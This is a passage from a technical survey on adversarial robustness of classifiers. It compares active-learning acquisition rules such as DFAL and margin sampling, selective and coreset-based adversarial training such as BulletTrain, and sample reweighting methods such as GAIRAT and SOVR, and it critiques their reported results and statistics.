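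However, margin sampling, a much simpler rule that needs no gradients, did just as well as DFAL. It picks the images with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities. It finished 0.1 to 0.3 points ahead of DFAL in five of the six combinations and 0.2 points behind in the other. With 5,000 test images, differences that small could easily be chance.

In *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with a variant of DFAL that uses the BIM attack to measure distance to the decision boundary. They trained a larger network, ResNet-18, three times for each method. Their main score is the area under the curve of accuracy against number of labels, which reflects accuracy throughout labelling.

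| Dataset | BIM distance | Margin sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.968 | 0.973 | 0.957 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.844 | 0.843 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.797 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.830 | 0.858 | 0.828 |

The distance-based method beat random selection on all four datasets, but only barely on two, where it did clearly worse than margin sampling. Zhan and colleagues give no result for it on some of the other datasets, apparently because it took too long to run. They also found no significant difference between margin sampling and the other rules based on the model's uncertainty. The minimum perturbation doesn't seem to improve selection enough to justify the time it takes to compute.

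Newer studies often leave out distance-based selection. *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025) compares seven acquisition functions, including entropy and margin sampling, and none uses an attack. DFAL is now mainly of historical interest, although no single method has replaced it. According to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), the best acquisition function depends on the labelling budget and dataset size, and researchers have recently tried to choose among the functions during training.

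### Using attacks to search for sentences

Adding a small perturbation to a sentence doesn't always produce another sentence, so DFAL's perturbed copies have no direct equivalent in text. *Active Sentence Learning by Adversarial Uncertainty Sampling in Discrete Space* (Ru, Feng and colleagues, 2020) instead uses attacks to search the pool. The method takes a batch of labelled sentences and pushes their encodings towards the decision boundary. It then finds the unlabelled sentences whose encodings are nearest to the perturbed ones, mixes in some random unlabelled sentences, and sends those with the highest entropy to be labelled.

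This method doesn't rank sentences by minimum perturbation. Its main advantage is speed, because it attacks one small batch instead of the whole pool. With DeepFool as the attack, each selection was 14 to 52 times as fast as computing entropy for every unlabelled sentence. The table gives the DeepFool version's accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, after people had labelled 2 and 10 per cent of the data.

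| Task | DeepFool search | Entropy over whole pool | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 88.7 / 91.6 | 87.7 / 91.3 | 87.8 / 90.3 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.2 / 51.2 | 49.1 / 51.4 | 49.5 / 51.4 |
| Detecting paraphrases | 67.9 / 71.6 | 62.1 / 71.5 | 67.3 / 71.2 |
| News topics | 90.7 / 93.1 | 90.3 / 93.0 | 89.9 / 92.2 |

The search helped most when labels were scarce. With 10 per cent of the data labelled, it was within 0.3 points of entropy selection on every task. Ru and colleagues also measured the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the full scan found sentences with smaller gaps than the search did. So with 2 per cent labelled, the sentences closest to the boundary weren't the most useful. Ru and colleagues think the search did better because it is fast enough to run after every batch, so it can keep up with a boundary that moves quickly early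 in training. The random sentences may also have helped by adding variety.

*Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines an attack with an explicit preference for varied sentences. A virtual adversarial perturbation is a small change that alters the model's output probabilities as much as possible, and it can be computed without a label. The researchers report that their method matched or beat strong baselines on four text datasets.

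### Choosing samples for an adversarially trained model

These results are all for accuracy on unaltered inputs. Guo and colleagues also measured accuracy under AutoAttack. With ordinary training, it was at most 0.20 per cent for every acquisition function, so choosing fragile images to label did not make the model resistant to attack. When they used adversarial training in each round instead, the ranking of the acquisition functions changed. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, at the end of training. The last column is for their new method, DRE.

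| Dataset | Network | DFAL | Entropy | Margin sampling | Random | DRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 63.9 | 67.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet5 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 31.9 | 33.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | VGG8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 21.4 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 33.7 | 37.4 | 38.7 |
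| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 33.7 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 36.8 | 37.9 |

Random selection beat all 10 established alternatives in every row. Guo and colleagues report that all 180 statistical tests favoured it. Those tests overstate the certainty of this result because they appear to compare successive rounds of the same runs, which share most of their labelled images. The choice of test images alone gives most of these figures a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points. Random selection's lead over DFAL is far larger than this error on the first three datasets but negligible for VGG16 and ResNet-18.

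DFAL looks better if accuracy on unaltered images also matters. That accuracy was 78.1 per cent with VGG16, compared with 70.0 for random selection, and 81.1 per cent with ResNet-18, compared with 75.3. The two methods were within about 1.2 points of each other on the other four combinations. A developer who wanted both kinds of accuracy might therefore have preferred DFAL for two of the networks, but would have found it hard to know which two in advance.

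Guo and colleagues blame the poor results on unrepresentative selections. For each acquisition function, they compared the entropies of the selected images with those of the whole pool. On SVHN, the functions whose selections differed most from the pool tended to produce the least robust models, with an average correlation of −0.65 over 18 rounds. This makes sense if a model needs labels for typical images to keep the boundary away from them. But a correlation across 11 functions is weak evidence that unrepresentative selections caused the poor results, because the functions differ in many other ways.

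DRE (density-based robust sampling with entropy) tests this explanation. It divides the pool into 50 bands by entropy and draws images from each band in proportion to its size, so the selected images have about the same entropy distribution as the pool. DRE beat random selection in five of the six rows, by 1.1 to 3.8 points.

That gain is larger than one might expect, since a random selection already matches the pool on average. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence against concentrating on the boundary than they are for controlling the distribution of entropy.

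Recent work on robustness in active learning often addresses problems other than deliberate attacks. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, is about stopping models from relying on misleading associations, such as a background that usually appears with one class. Guo and colleagues' comparison still seems to be the most direct evidence about acquisition functions and deliberate attacks.

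### Could an attackability detector choose the samples?

DFAL measures distance to the decision boundary of the model being trained, whereas Raina and Gales's detector uses several fully trained models. They suggested "active adversarial training" as a use for attackability but didn't try it. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a detector as an acquisition function.

The best argument for using fully trained models to choose the inputs is that the current model's boundary is unreliable when there are few labels, while theirs is much more accurate. In the example of the 1,000 points, they could identify the two points on either side of the threshold, so locating it would take two labels instead of 10.

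But those models needed labels to learn the threshold. Raina and Gales trained each of their classifiers on 40,000 labelled images, 40 times the 1,000 labels at which Ducoffe and Precioso compared methods. A developer who had such classifiers could use them to label the pool, since they were usually right. The detector would make more sense if the classifiers came from a related task, such as scans from another hospital. It would then have to work on a new kind of data, and neither the image experiments nor *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* established that it can.

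The detector's ranking also stays fixed while the new model learns, so images from one pair of similar classes could keep ranking high after the model has learned to tell them apart. DFAL recalculates its distances every round, so its choice of images can change as the model learns.

Samples that are easy to attack may also be poor choices to label. Some are ambiguous, and people may disagree about their labels. Others may be near-duplicates, so labelling all of them adds little to labelling one. Forhad and Shi (2026) found in *Deep Active Re-Labeling* that moderate label noise could make active learning worse than random selection, because a wrong label does more damage on a sample that strongly influences the boundary. In most of their experiments, errors were equally likely for every image. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on ambiguous images, which would do more harm to methods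 that select them.

Forhad and Shi also used DFAL to choose which existing labels to check again. On MNIST with 30 per cent of labels wrong, DFAL reached a final accuracy of 89 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for checking labels at random and 95 per cent for their own method. When the errors swapped similar digits, such as 1 and 7, DFAL reached 80.9 per cent, random checking 74.2 per cent and their own method 84.9 per cent. A small minimum perturbation may therefore be more useful for finding mistakes of that kind than for choosing new samples.

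### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start every method with the same labelled images and pool, and compare the detector with random selection, margin sampling, DFAL and DRE. Including random selection is essential because the simple methods don't always beat it. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a comparison of seven strategies on environmental recordings in which margin sampling was the only one that never beat random selection.

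Another baseline should use the average logit margin of the seen models, with the margins rescaled so that no model dominates. If the detector did no better than this average, training it on attack results would have added nothing. The labels used to train the seen models should count towards the detector's budget. Alternatively, every method could have access to those models, such as by starting from one of their encoders. Either all methods or none should add perturbed copies, and all should choose from the same random subset of the pool.

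The experiment should include both ordinary and adversarial training, since Guo and colleagues' ranking of the methods depended on the type of training. It should measure clean accuracy and accuracy under a strong attack over several runs. Using real annotators would show whether easily attacked samples are harder to label, and removing near-duplicates from the pool would show whether these duplicates affect the ranking.

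Researchers should publish the whole learning curve for each method, because a method can lead at 100 labels and trail at 1,000. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* recommends summarising each curve by the area under it relative to random selection's, or by the ratio of the labels the method needs to the labels random selection needs. If random selection needed 2,000 labels to reach some accuracy and the detector needed 1,500, the ratio would be 0.75. If training the seen models had taken another 40,000 labels, including them in the detector's total would raise the ratio to 20.75.

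## Can adversarial training attack only the most attackable samples?

Active learning selects samples to reduce the amount of labeling needed. The samples in adversarial training are already labeled, so selecting them well could instead save computation, most of which goes into the attacks. Raina and Gales suggested attacking only the most attackable samples, which they call active adversarial training. This is worthwhile only if it produces a more robust model than simpler methods that use the same amount of computation.

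### What attacking fewer samples saves

Count one forward and backward pass through the model as one pass. A PGD attack with N steps takes N passes, and updating the model takes one more. If a share f of the samples is attacked and the model trains on the rest unaltered, the average cost per sample is

$$1 + fN$$

With a 10-step attack, training takes 11 passes for an attacked sample and 1 for a clean one. Attacking 40 per cent of the samples therefore takes an average of 5 passes per sample, about 55 per cent fewer than attacking all of them. Leaving the other 60 per cent out of training would lower the average to 4.4. The reduction is smaller when the attack has fewer steps. With single-step FGSM, attacking every sample takes 2 passes per sample and attacking 40 per cent takes an average of 1.4, which is 30 per cent fewer.

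These figures don't include the compute used for scoring. If scoring takes one extra pass per sample in every epoch (one run through the training data), the average rises from 5 to 6 passes. With the same average, random selection could attack 50 per cent of the samples instead of 40.

Raina and Gales's detector needs to score each image only once, but preparing it takes a lot of computation. Over 100 epochs, attacking only 40 per cent of the samples saves 600 passes per sample. Training three seen models of the same size on the same data for 200 epochs each would also take 600 passes per sample, cancelling the saving unless those models already existed.

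Instead of selecting samples at random, one could use five passes per sample to run a four-step attack on every sample, or to run the full 10-step attack on every sample for 45 per cent as many epochs.

### The trial by Raina and Gales

Raina and Gales tried active adversarial training on a small scale in an appendix. They took a trained Wide ResNet and trained it further on attacked CIFAR-10 validation images, which they chose at random, by entropy or with the detector. They then tested it using PGD with a budget of 0.03. They report that attacking 40 per cent of the images gives competitive robustness.

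This evidence is thin because it comes from one figure for one model and one dataset, with no test against a stronger attack such as AutoAttack. The pixel scale is also uncertain, so the budget of 0.03 could be close to the usual 8/255 or only about 2/255. Raina and Gales didn't train a model from scratch, where attacking fewer samples would matter most.

The detectors appear to have been trained on the same validation images that they then ranked. If so, the trial doesn't show how well they would rank new images. It also doesn't show that they save computation, because their training labels came from attacking all of those images on three models. Anyone with those results could rank the images by the measured distances without a detector. Training the detectors on half of the validation images and ranking the other half would have been a better test.

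Liang and colleagues also suggest using attackability scores for adversarial training. Their texture measure would take less preparation, since it needs no seen models. Attacks succeed more often on low-scoring images, but that doesn't show that training on those images makes a model more robust.

### BulletTrain

*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea in full training runs. For each new batch, its method predicts which samples an attack on the current model would flip. It sorts the batch into outliers, which the model gets wrong even without an attack; boundary samples, which the model gets right until they are attacked; and robust samples, which the model gets right either way.

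An experiment on MNIST shows why Hua and colleagues focus on boundary samples. Training with seven-step PGD attacks on every image gave a robust accuracy of 90.6 per cent. They then used a separate attack to sort the images into groups, and left one group at a time unattacked during training. Without attacks on boundary samples, robust accuracy stayed below 40 per cent. It reached 89.2 per cent without attacks on robust samples, and without attacks on outliers it was about 1 point above the 90.6 per cent baseline.

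The result for outliers suggests caution in using Raina and Gales's labels to choose which images to attack. Many misclassified images count as attackable under those labels, so a detector trained on them would select images that BulletTrain does not attack.

Sorting images by attacking them would use up the computation BulletTrain is meant to save, so it sorts them by the variance of the model's class probabilities on the clean image. With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.16, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have a variance of 0.004. This variance is the image's score, with a minus sign added if the prediction is wrong. BulletTrain treats the highest-scoring samples as robust and sets their number from the robust accuracy on recent batches, reduced by a fifth as a precaution. If that accuracy is 60 per cent, the top 48 of 100 samples count as robust. If the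 model misclassifies 18, the remaining 34 count as boundary samples.

Most of the experiments used TRADES or MART, two forms of adversarial training whose loss combines accuracy on clean images with a penalty for vulnerability to attack. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues gave boundary samples 10 attack steps, robust samples two and outliers none. On average, 28 per cent of samples were boundary samples and 54 per cent were robust, so training took about 4.9 passes per sample instead of 11. Training time fell by 55 per cent, while robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only from 56.6 to 56.4 per cent.

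When robust samples got no attack steps, the time saved rose to 63 per cent but robust accuracy dropped to 52.1 per cent. This version is the closest to active adversarial training, because it attacks about a quarter of the samples and trains normally on the rest. The drop suggests that samples which already withstand an attack still need some attack steps to stay robust.

Hua and colleagues also compared BulletTrain with using fewer attack steps on every image. When both methods were three times as fast as full TRADES, BulletTrain reached 55.9 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 50.6 per cent for training with a two-step attack on every image. This is good evidence that even a crude prediction of attackability can help allocate computation better.

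The results look less favourable under stronger attacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) retested BulletTrain on a smaller network, ResNet-18, in *Less is More*. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed compared with attacking every sample in full.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | +1.87 | +1.07 | −1.01 | −3.38 | −1.13 |
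| CIFAR-10 | MART | +4.33 | +2.71 | −1.95 | −6.19 | −3.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | +3.58 | +1.92 | +0.73 | −1.31 | +0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | +2.59 | −0.02 | −0.94 | −1.93 | −1.11 |

BulletTrain cut training time by about 55 per cent with TRADES and 39 per cent with MART. It mostly helped on clean images and against small perturbations, and it did worst against large ones. This fits how it works, since a sample just far enough from the boundary gets few further attacks to push it away. Hua and colleagues had found, using 20-step PGD, that BulletTrain slightly improved the robustness of MART on CIFAR-10. But Li and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack and found a loss of more than 3 points.

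### Training on a representative subset

Another approach is to train on a coreset, a small weighted set of samples chosen to stand in for the whole. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, choose the subset S and weights γ that minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_{i \in V} g_i - \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j\, g_j\Big\|$$

where V is the full training set and g_i is the gradient of the loss on the attacked version of sample i with respect to the model's parameters. Suppose four samples have gradients (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Choosing one sample of each kind and giving each a weight of 2 reproduces the full sum, (2, 2). If the first two were the most attackable, choosing them would leave out half of what the model should learn, whatever their weights.

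A theorem supports this rule. If the loss is convex and its steepness is at most σ, then after T epochs

$$\min_t L(\theta_t) - L(\theta^*) \le \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t$$

The left side is the gap between the lowest loss reached and the best possible loss. Δ limits how far the parameters can be from their best values, and Γ_t is the mismatch between the two gradients at epoch t. Longer training shrinks the first term, but the second stays large unless the subset's gradient closely matches the full gradient. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

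Computing the gradients requires an attack on every training image, so Dolatabadi and colleagues reselect the coreset only every few epochs. They used half of the training images for CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 30 per cent for SVHN. With GradMatch, one of their two selection algorithms, training took 43 to 68 per cent less time. Robust accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +3.8 points, but they measured it with attacks similar to those used in training rather than with AutoAttack.

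Discarding data can improve robustness, probably because training on a coreset takes fewer updates. Long adversarial training can make a model less robust on new images, which researchers call robust overfitting. A further experiment supports this explanation. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD.

| Training images | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
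| All | full number | 45.5% | 2,713 |
| Half, chosen by GradMatch | full number | 42.2% | 1,364 |
| All | half | 48.9% | 1,024 |
| Half, chosen by GradMatch | half | 49.0% | 523 |

Training on all the data for half as many epochs was faster than training on the coreset for the full number, and produced a more robust model. (Halving the epochs cut the time by 62 per cent instead of the expected 50, so the machines may not have been equally fast, but the difference in robustness is large either way.) Once training had been shortened, using the coreset halved the time again without reducing robustness. Any claim that a selection method saves time should therefore be checked against training on all the data for fewer epochs.

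Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried training normally on the images outside the coreset instead of leaving them out. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 80.7 to 84.3 per cent but lowered robust accuracy from 45.2 to 40.1 per cent. Active adversarial training could also lose robustness if it trained on the unselected samples without attacking them. It might lose less than the coreset method did if those samples were really hard to attack, since a coreset chosen to be representative leaves out many attackable images.

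Li and colleagues used smaller coresets and lost more robustness. They kept 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, chosen either by matching gradients or by how well a model trained on them would classify attacked validation images. With TRADES, this cut training time by 67 to 71 per cent, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.1 per cent to 42.2 with gradient matching and 41.6 with the other rule. On CIFAR-100, where they kept half of the images, it fell from 23.4 per cent to between 20 and 21. BulletTrain was faster than either rule on CIFAR-100 and lost no robustness. In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe the pruned models' accuracy as similar or superior to that of models trained on all the data, but under AutoAttack every pruned model in their main comparisons did worse.

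### Does informed selection beat random selection?

Dolatabadi and colleagues report that GradMatch gave a lower robust error than random selection at every coreset size they compared. At the same coreset size, GradMatch takes longer because choosing images at random takes no time, but the difference is probably small. In their Wide ResNet runs, reselecting every epoch instead of every 10 lengthened training only from about 520 to about 580 minutes, which implies that selection every 10 epochs took about 1 per cent of the total. (Selection probably used a faster attack than training did, since running the same attack on every image in every epoch would have taken far longer.) But GradMatch selects representative samples rather than attackable ones, so we can learn little about attackability from its success.

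In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested a rule closer to attackability. They removed part of the data once, early in training, either at random or by dropping equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss samples. They trained with a single-step attack and averaged each CIFAR-10 result over 30 models.

| Images removed | Rule | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
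|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 44.6% | 30.2 |
| 20% | random | 39.6% | 25.6 |
| 20% | loss | 37.8% | 26.4 |
| 60% | random | 33.5% | 16.0 |
| 60% | loss | 25.3% | 16.6 |

Random removal was slightly faster and clearly more robust. With 30 models per result, chance can't explain either difference. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried removing samples from only one end of the loss range. Removing the lowest-loss samples, which leaves the hardest ones, was especially harmful. Removing the highest-loss samples reduced robust accuracy only slightly more than random removal did. They suggest that high-loss samples include outliers and wrong labels, which have more influence once the easy samples are gone.

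On MNIST, the loss-based rule did better than random removal. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that it beat training on all the data, but only by 0.06 points. The standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Later work also gives little reason to keep only the most attackable samples. *PUMA* (2024) studied pruning by distance to the decision boundary on the very large, partly synthetic image sets now used to train the most robust models. It reports that removing easy samples doesn't work well in adversarial training. Removing difficult samples, which earlier research had recommended, no longer improved robustness on these sets and reduced clean accuracy.

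In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) keep the samples whose loss changes least steeply with the input, on average over training. These tend to be harder to attack, so the choice is the opposite of what an attackability ranking would suggest. They report accuracy under attack up to 5 per cent higher than with other coreset methods under TRADES, and up to 7 per cent higher under ordinary training. Measuring the steepness requires first training a model on the data. This extra step would matter less if, as Ramesh and colleagues argue, the score is a property of the dataset that other models can reuse.

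In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation needed for scoring by calculating importance scores on a small dataset and extrapolating them to a much larger one. They report that pruning this way maintains robustness. An attackability detector could work similarly, using attacks on a few thousand images to estimate scores for millions.

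These pruning results concern which samples to keep, whereas active adversarial training has to decide which to attack. The most encouraging evidence for attacking selectively is BulletTrain's advantage over shorter attacks on every image, but it doesn't show that choosing samples by attackability beats choosing them at random with the same total compute. A simple control would be to shuffle BulletTrain's scores among the correctly classified samples in each batch. The number of samples getting 10 steps and the number getting two would stay the same, as would the compute, so any loss of robustness would measure what the prediction contributes. A detector could replace the scores in the same experiment, provided that its total compute included its seen models and their attacks.

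## Should the most attackable samples count more or less in adversarial training?

Adversarial training normally attacks every sample with the same budget and gives every attacked sample the same weight in the loss. BulletTrain showed that skipping attacks saves computation. Reweighting the samples still requires running the attacks, so it is only worthwhile if it makes the model more robust. Researchers disagree about whether the most attackable samples should get more weight or less. Samples near the decision boundary show where the boundary needs to move, which is a reason to give them more weight. But some of them are ambiguous or mislabelled, and forcing the model to fit them may make it worse at everything else.

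### Weighting by margin or entropy

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, multiply each sample's loss by

$$w = e^{-\alpha\,(p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k)}$$

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the true class after the attack. The term in brackets is the margin in probability, which runs from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). At α = 2, the weights range from 7.4 down to 0.14. At α = 0.1, they range only from 1.11 to 0.90, which is close to equal weighting.

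The table compares equal weights with the best α that Zeng and colleagues report for each case. Accuracy is in per cent. The attack was PGD, with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 10 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Best α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.1 | 82.0 → 81.6 | 49.3 → 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 2.0 | 82.9 → 83.4 | 53.4 → 54.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 0.1 | 35.0 → 35.8 | 22.3 → 23.2 |
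| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 2.0 | 45.4 → 45.7 | 27.9 → 28.7 |

All the gains under attack are below one point and could easily be due to chance. With PGD training on Tiny ImageNet, raising α from 0.1 to 0.25 lowered accuracy under attack to 21.4 per cent, worse than with equal weights. On MNIST, weighting helped PGD training by 1.3 points but hurt TRADES by 0.4 points.

Zeng and colleagues report larger gains against an attacker who chooses vulnerable images more often, which they model by weighting the test images with the same formula. On CIFAR-10 with α = 2, the weighted accuracy of TRADES rose from 19.8 to 23.6 per cent.

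But a model can improve on this measure without resisting any more attacks. Suppose half the attacked images have a margin of 0.5 and the other half −0.5. The weighted accuracy is 12 per cent. If the model becomes less confident and the margins shrink to 0.25 and −0.25, the weighted accuracy rises to 27 per cent, although the same images resist the attack. Some of the reported gain may come from lower confidence.

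Kim and colleagues (2021) instead weight samples by the entropy of the model's output, so that uncertain predictions count more. When the model makes a confident mistake, such as giving 99 per cent probability to the wrong class, its output has low entropy, so the sample gets little extra weight from Kim and colleagues but nearly the maximum from Zeng and colleagues.

### Weighting by the number of attack steps survived

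The best-known method of this kind is GAIRAT, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked sample, so training should concentrate on those near the boundary. They estimate a sample's distance to the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps that it survives out of K, and set its weight to

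$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

GAIRAT's main experiments used K = 10 and λ = 0. A sample that the model misclassifies before any attack has κ = 0 and a weight of 0.99995. One that survives five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that survives all ten has a weight of 0.00005. GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch. If 20 samples in a batch of 100 survive no steps, 20 survive five and 60 survive all ten, the last 60 together get about 0.01 per cent of the total weight, so they have almost no effect on training even though GAIRAT computes attacks on them.

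Distances are not very informative early in training, so GAIRAT weights all samples equally at first, for 60 of the 120 epochs in the main experiments. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, in per cent, as medians of five runs. It also includes Friendly Adversarial Training, which uses weaker attacks on attackable samples. PGD+ runs 40 steps from each of five random starts. The first figure in each pair is for the epoch with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the second is for the last epoch.

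| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 86.9 / 86.6 | 52.0 / 46.7 | 51.3 / 46.1 |
| Friendly | 89.2 / 88.2 | 51.2 / 46.8 | 46.1 / 45.8 |
| GAIRAT | 85.8 / 85.5 | 57.8 / 53.8 | 55.6 / 50.3 |
| GAIRAT and Friendly | 88.6 / 88.4 | 56.2 / 50.6 | 53.5 / 47.5 |

GAIRAT's gain of four to seven points under attack, for about one point of clean accuracy, looked like a major advance.

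The first row also shows robust overfitting, in which a model loses robustness on new images during long training. Standard adversarial training peaked around epoch 60 and then lost about 5 points. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues claim that GAIRAT relieves this problem. GAIRAT did lose less under 20-step PGD, 4.1 points, but under PGD+ it lost 5.3 points, as much as standard training.

The results with TRADES were another warning sign. Adding the weights raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD by 6.9 points, from 56.4 to 63.3 per cent, but under PGD+ by only 2.4 points. Because the gain shrank this much under PGD+, a slightly stronger version of the same attack, a different attack may remove it altogether.

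### Why the gains disappeared under other attacks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) found such an attack, which multiplies the model's logits by 10 before computing the loss that guides PGD. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged, since the highest logit stays the highest, but it changes the direction in which PGD moves. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.8 to 43.9 per cent, and to 43.3 per cent with the scaled version of PGD+. The same scaling made the attack weaker against standard adversarial training, where the lowest accuracy was the 46.1 per cent in the table. GAIRAT's lowest accuracy was therefore about 3 points below that of the method it was meant to improve.

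The size of the logits can misdirect PGD. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, its closest rival 0.8, and eight other classes 0. The softmax probabilities are 0.21 for the true class, 0.17 for the rival and 0.62 for the other eight together. PGD changes the input to increase the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. The gradient of this loss pushes up each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability, so only 22 per cent of the upward push goes to the rival, the one class that could easily win. If all the logits are multiplied by 10, the rival gets 99.7 per cent of the push.

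Scaling has the opposite effect on a model with large logits. A margin of 4 becomes 40, the probability of the true class rounds to 1, and the gradient nearly vanishes. The scaled attack therefore worked less well against standard adversarial training. Hitaj and colleagues describe GAIRAT's weakness as gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack. Running PGD for more steps didn't expose the weakness, because each step followed the same misleading loss.

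Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, but Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) did in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. One of AutoAttack's components uses a loss that doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, so small logits can't weaken it in this way. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the methods that emphasise samples near the boundary did better than standard adversarial training under PGD, but all of them did worse than it against the most damaging of AutoAttack's components.

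Kanai and colleagues trace the problem to the logit margins on attacked training images. After standard adversarial training, these margins form two groups, small for difficult samples and large for easy ones. After training with GAIRAT and similar methods, they form a single group close to zero. These methods reduced the margins of the easy samples, which had almost no weight to keep them away from the boundary, without increasing those of the difficult samples.

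A model can have small margins without being fragile, because all its logits may be smaller. But that would only move the two groups closer together. The disappearance of the second group shows that the easy samples' margins shrank relative to those of the difficult ones.

### Replies and repairs

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues accept that GAIRAT doesn't work equally well against every attack, and argue that a defence trained on one attack can't be expected to. They report that under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy fell to around 40 per cent for both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training.

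Another version of GAIRAT trains on Carlini-Wagner examples as well as PGD examples and uses 500,000 extra images. It reached 59.64 per cent under AutoAttack, essentially the same as the 59.53 per cent for the method it was built on. In this version, a sample's PGD example gets weight w and its Carlini-Wagner example gets 1 − w. Every sample therefore counts the same in total, and w only determines how that total is split between the two attacks, so the version of GAIRAT that held up under AutoAttack had given up most of the emphasis on attackable samples.

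Kanai and colleagues kept the emphasis but changed the loss. For samples with small logit margins, their method, SOVR, replaces cross-entropy with the one-vs-the-rest loss

$$\ell = -z_y + \sum_k \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

where z_k is the logit of class k. Cross-entropy only rewards the true class for having a higher logit than the others, whereas this loss pushes the true logit above zero and all the others below it. With the logits from the example, cross-entropy is 1.6 and the one-vs-the-rest loss is 7.0.

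They also explain why larger weights achieve so little. If training could move a sample's logits freely, its margin under weighted cross-entropy would grow roughly as log(Kwt), where K is now the number of classes, w the weight and t the training time. Multiplying the weight by ten would add only about 2.3 to the margin, however long training lasts. Under the one-vs-the-rest loss, the margin would grow roughly as 2 log(wt), so it would eventually be about twice as large as under cross-entropy, whatever the weights are. This calculation leaves out the fact that samples share parameters in a real network, so the weights also affect which samples training favors when they conflict.

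Kanai and colleagues report that SOVR did better under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training, GAIRAT, MART, MMA and Kim and colleagues' entropy weighting. Combining SOVR with TRADES worked best. This suggests that emphasising attackable samples can help if the easy samples keep their weight.

### Hard samples and robust overfitting

The case for giving attackable samples less weight comes mainly from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They measure how hard each training sample is by the average loss on its attacked version over all epochs, then convert this average into a rank:

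$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) > \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here x̃ is a training sample drawn at random. Difficulty is near 1 for the hardest samples and near 0 for the easiest. For four samples with average losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.8, the difficulties are 0.125, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.875. Liu and colleagues found that the architecture and the length of training hardly affected the ranking. If this holds, researchers could compute the difficulties once and reuse them for other models.

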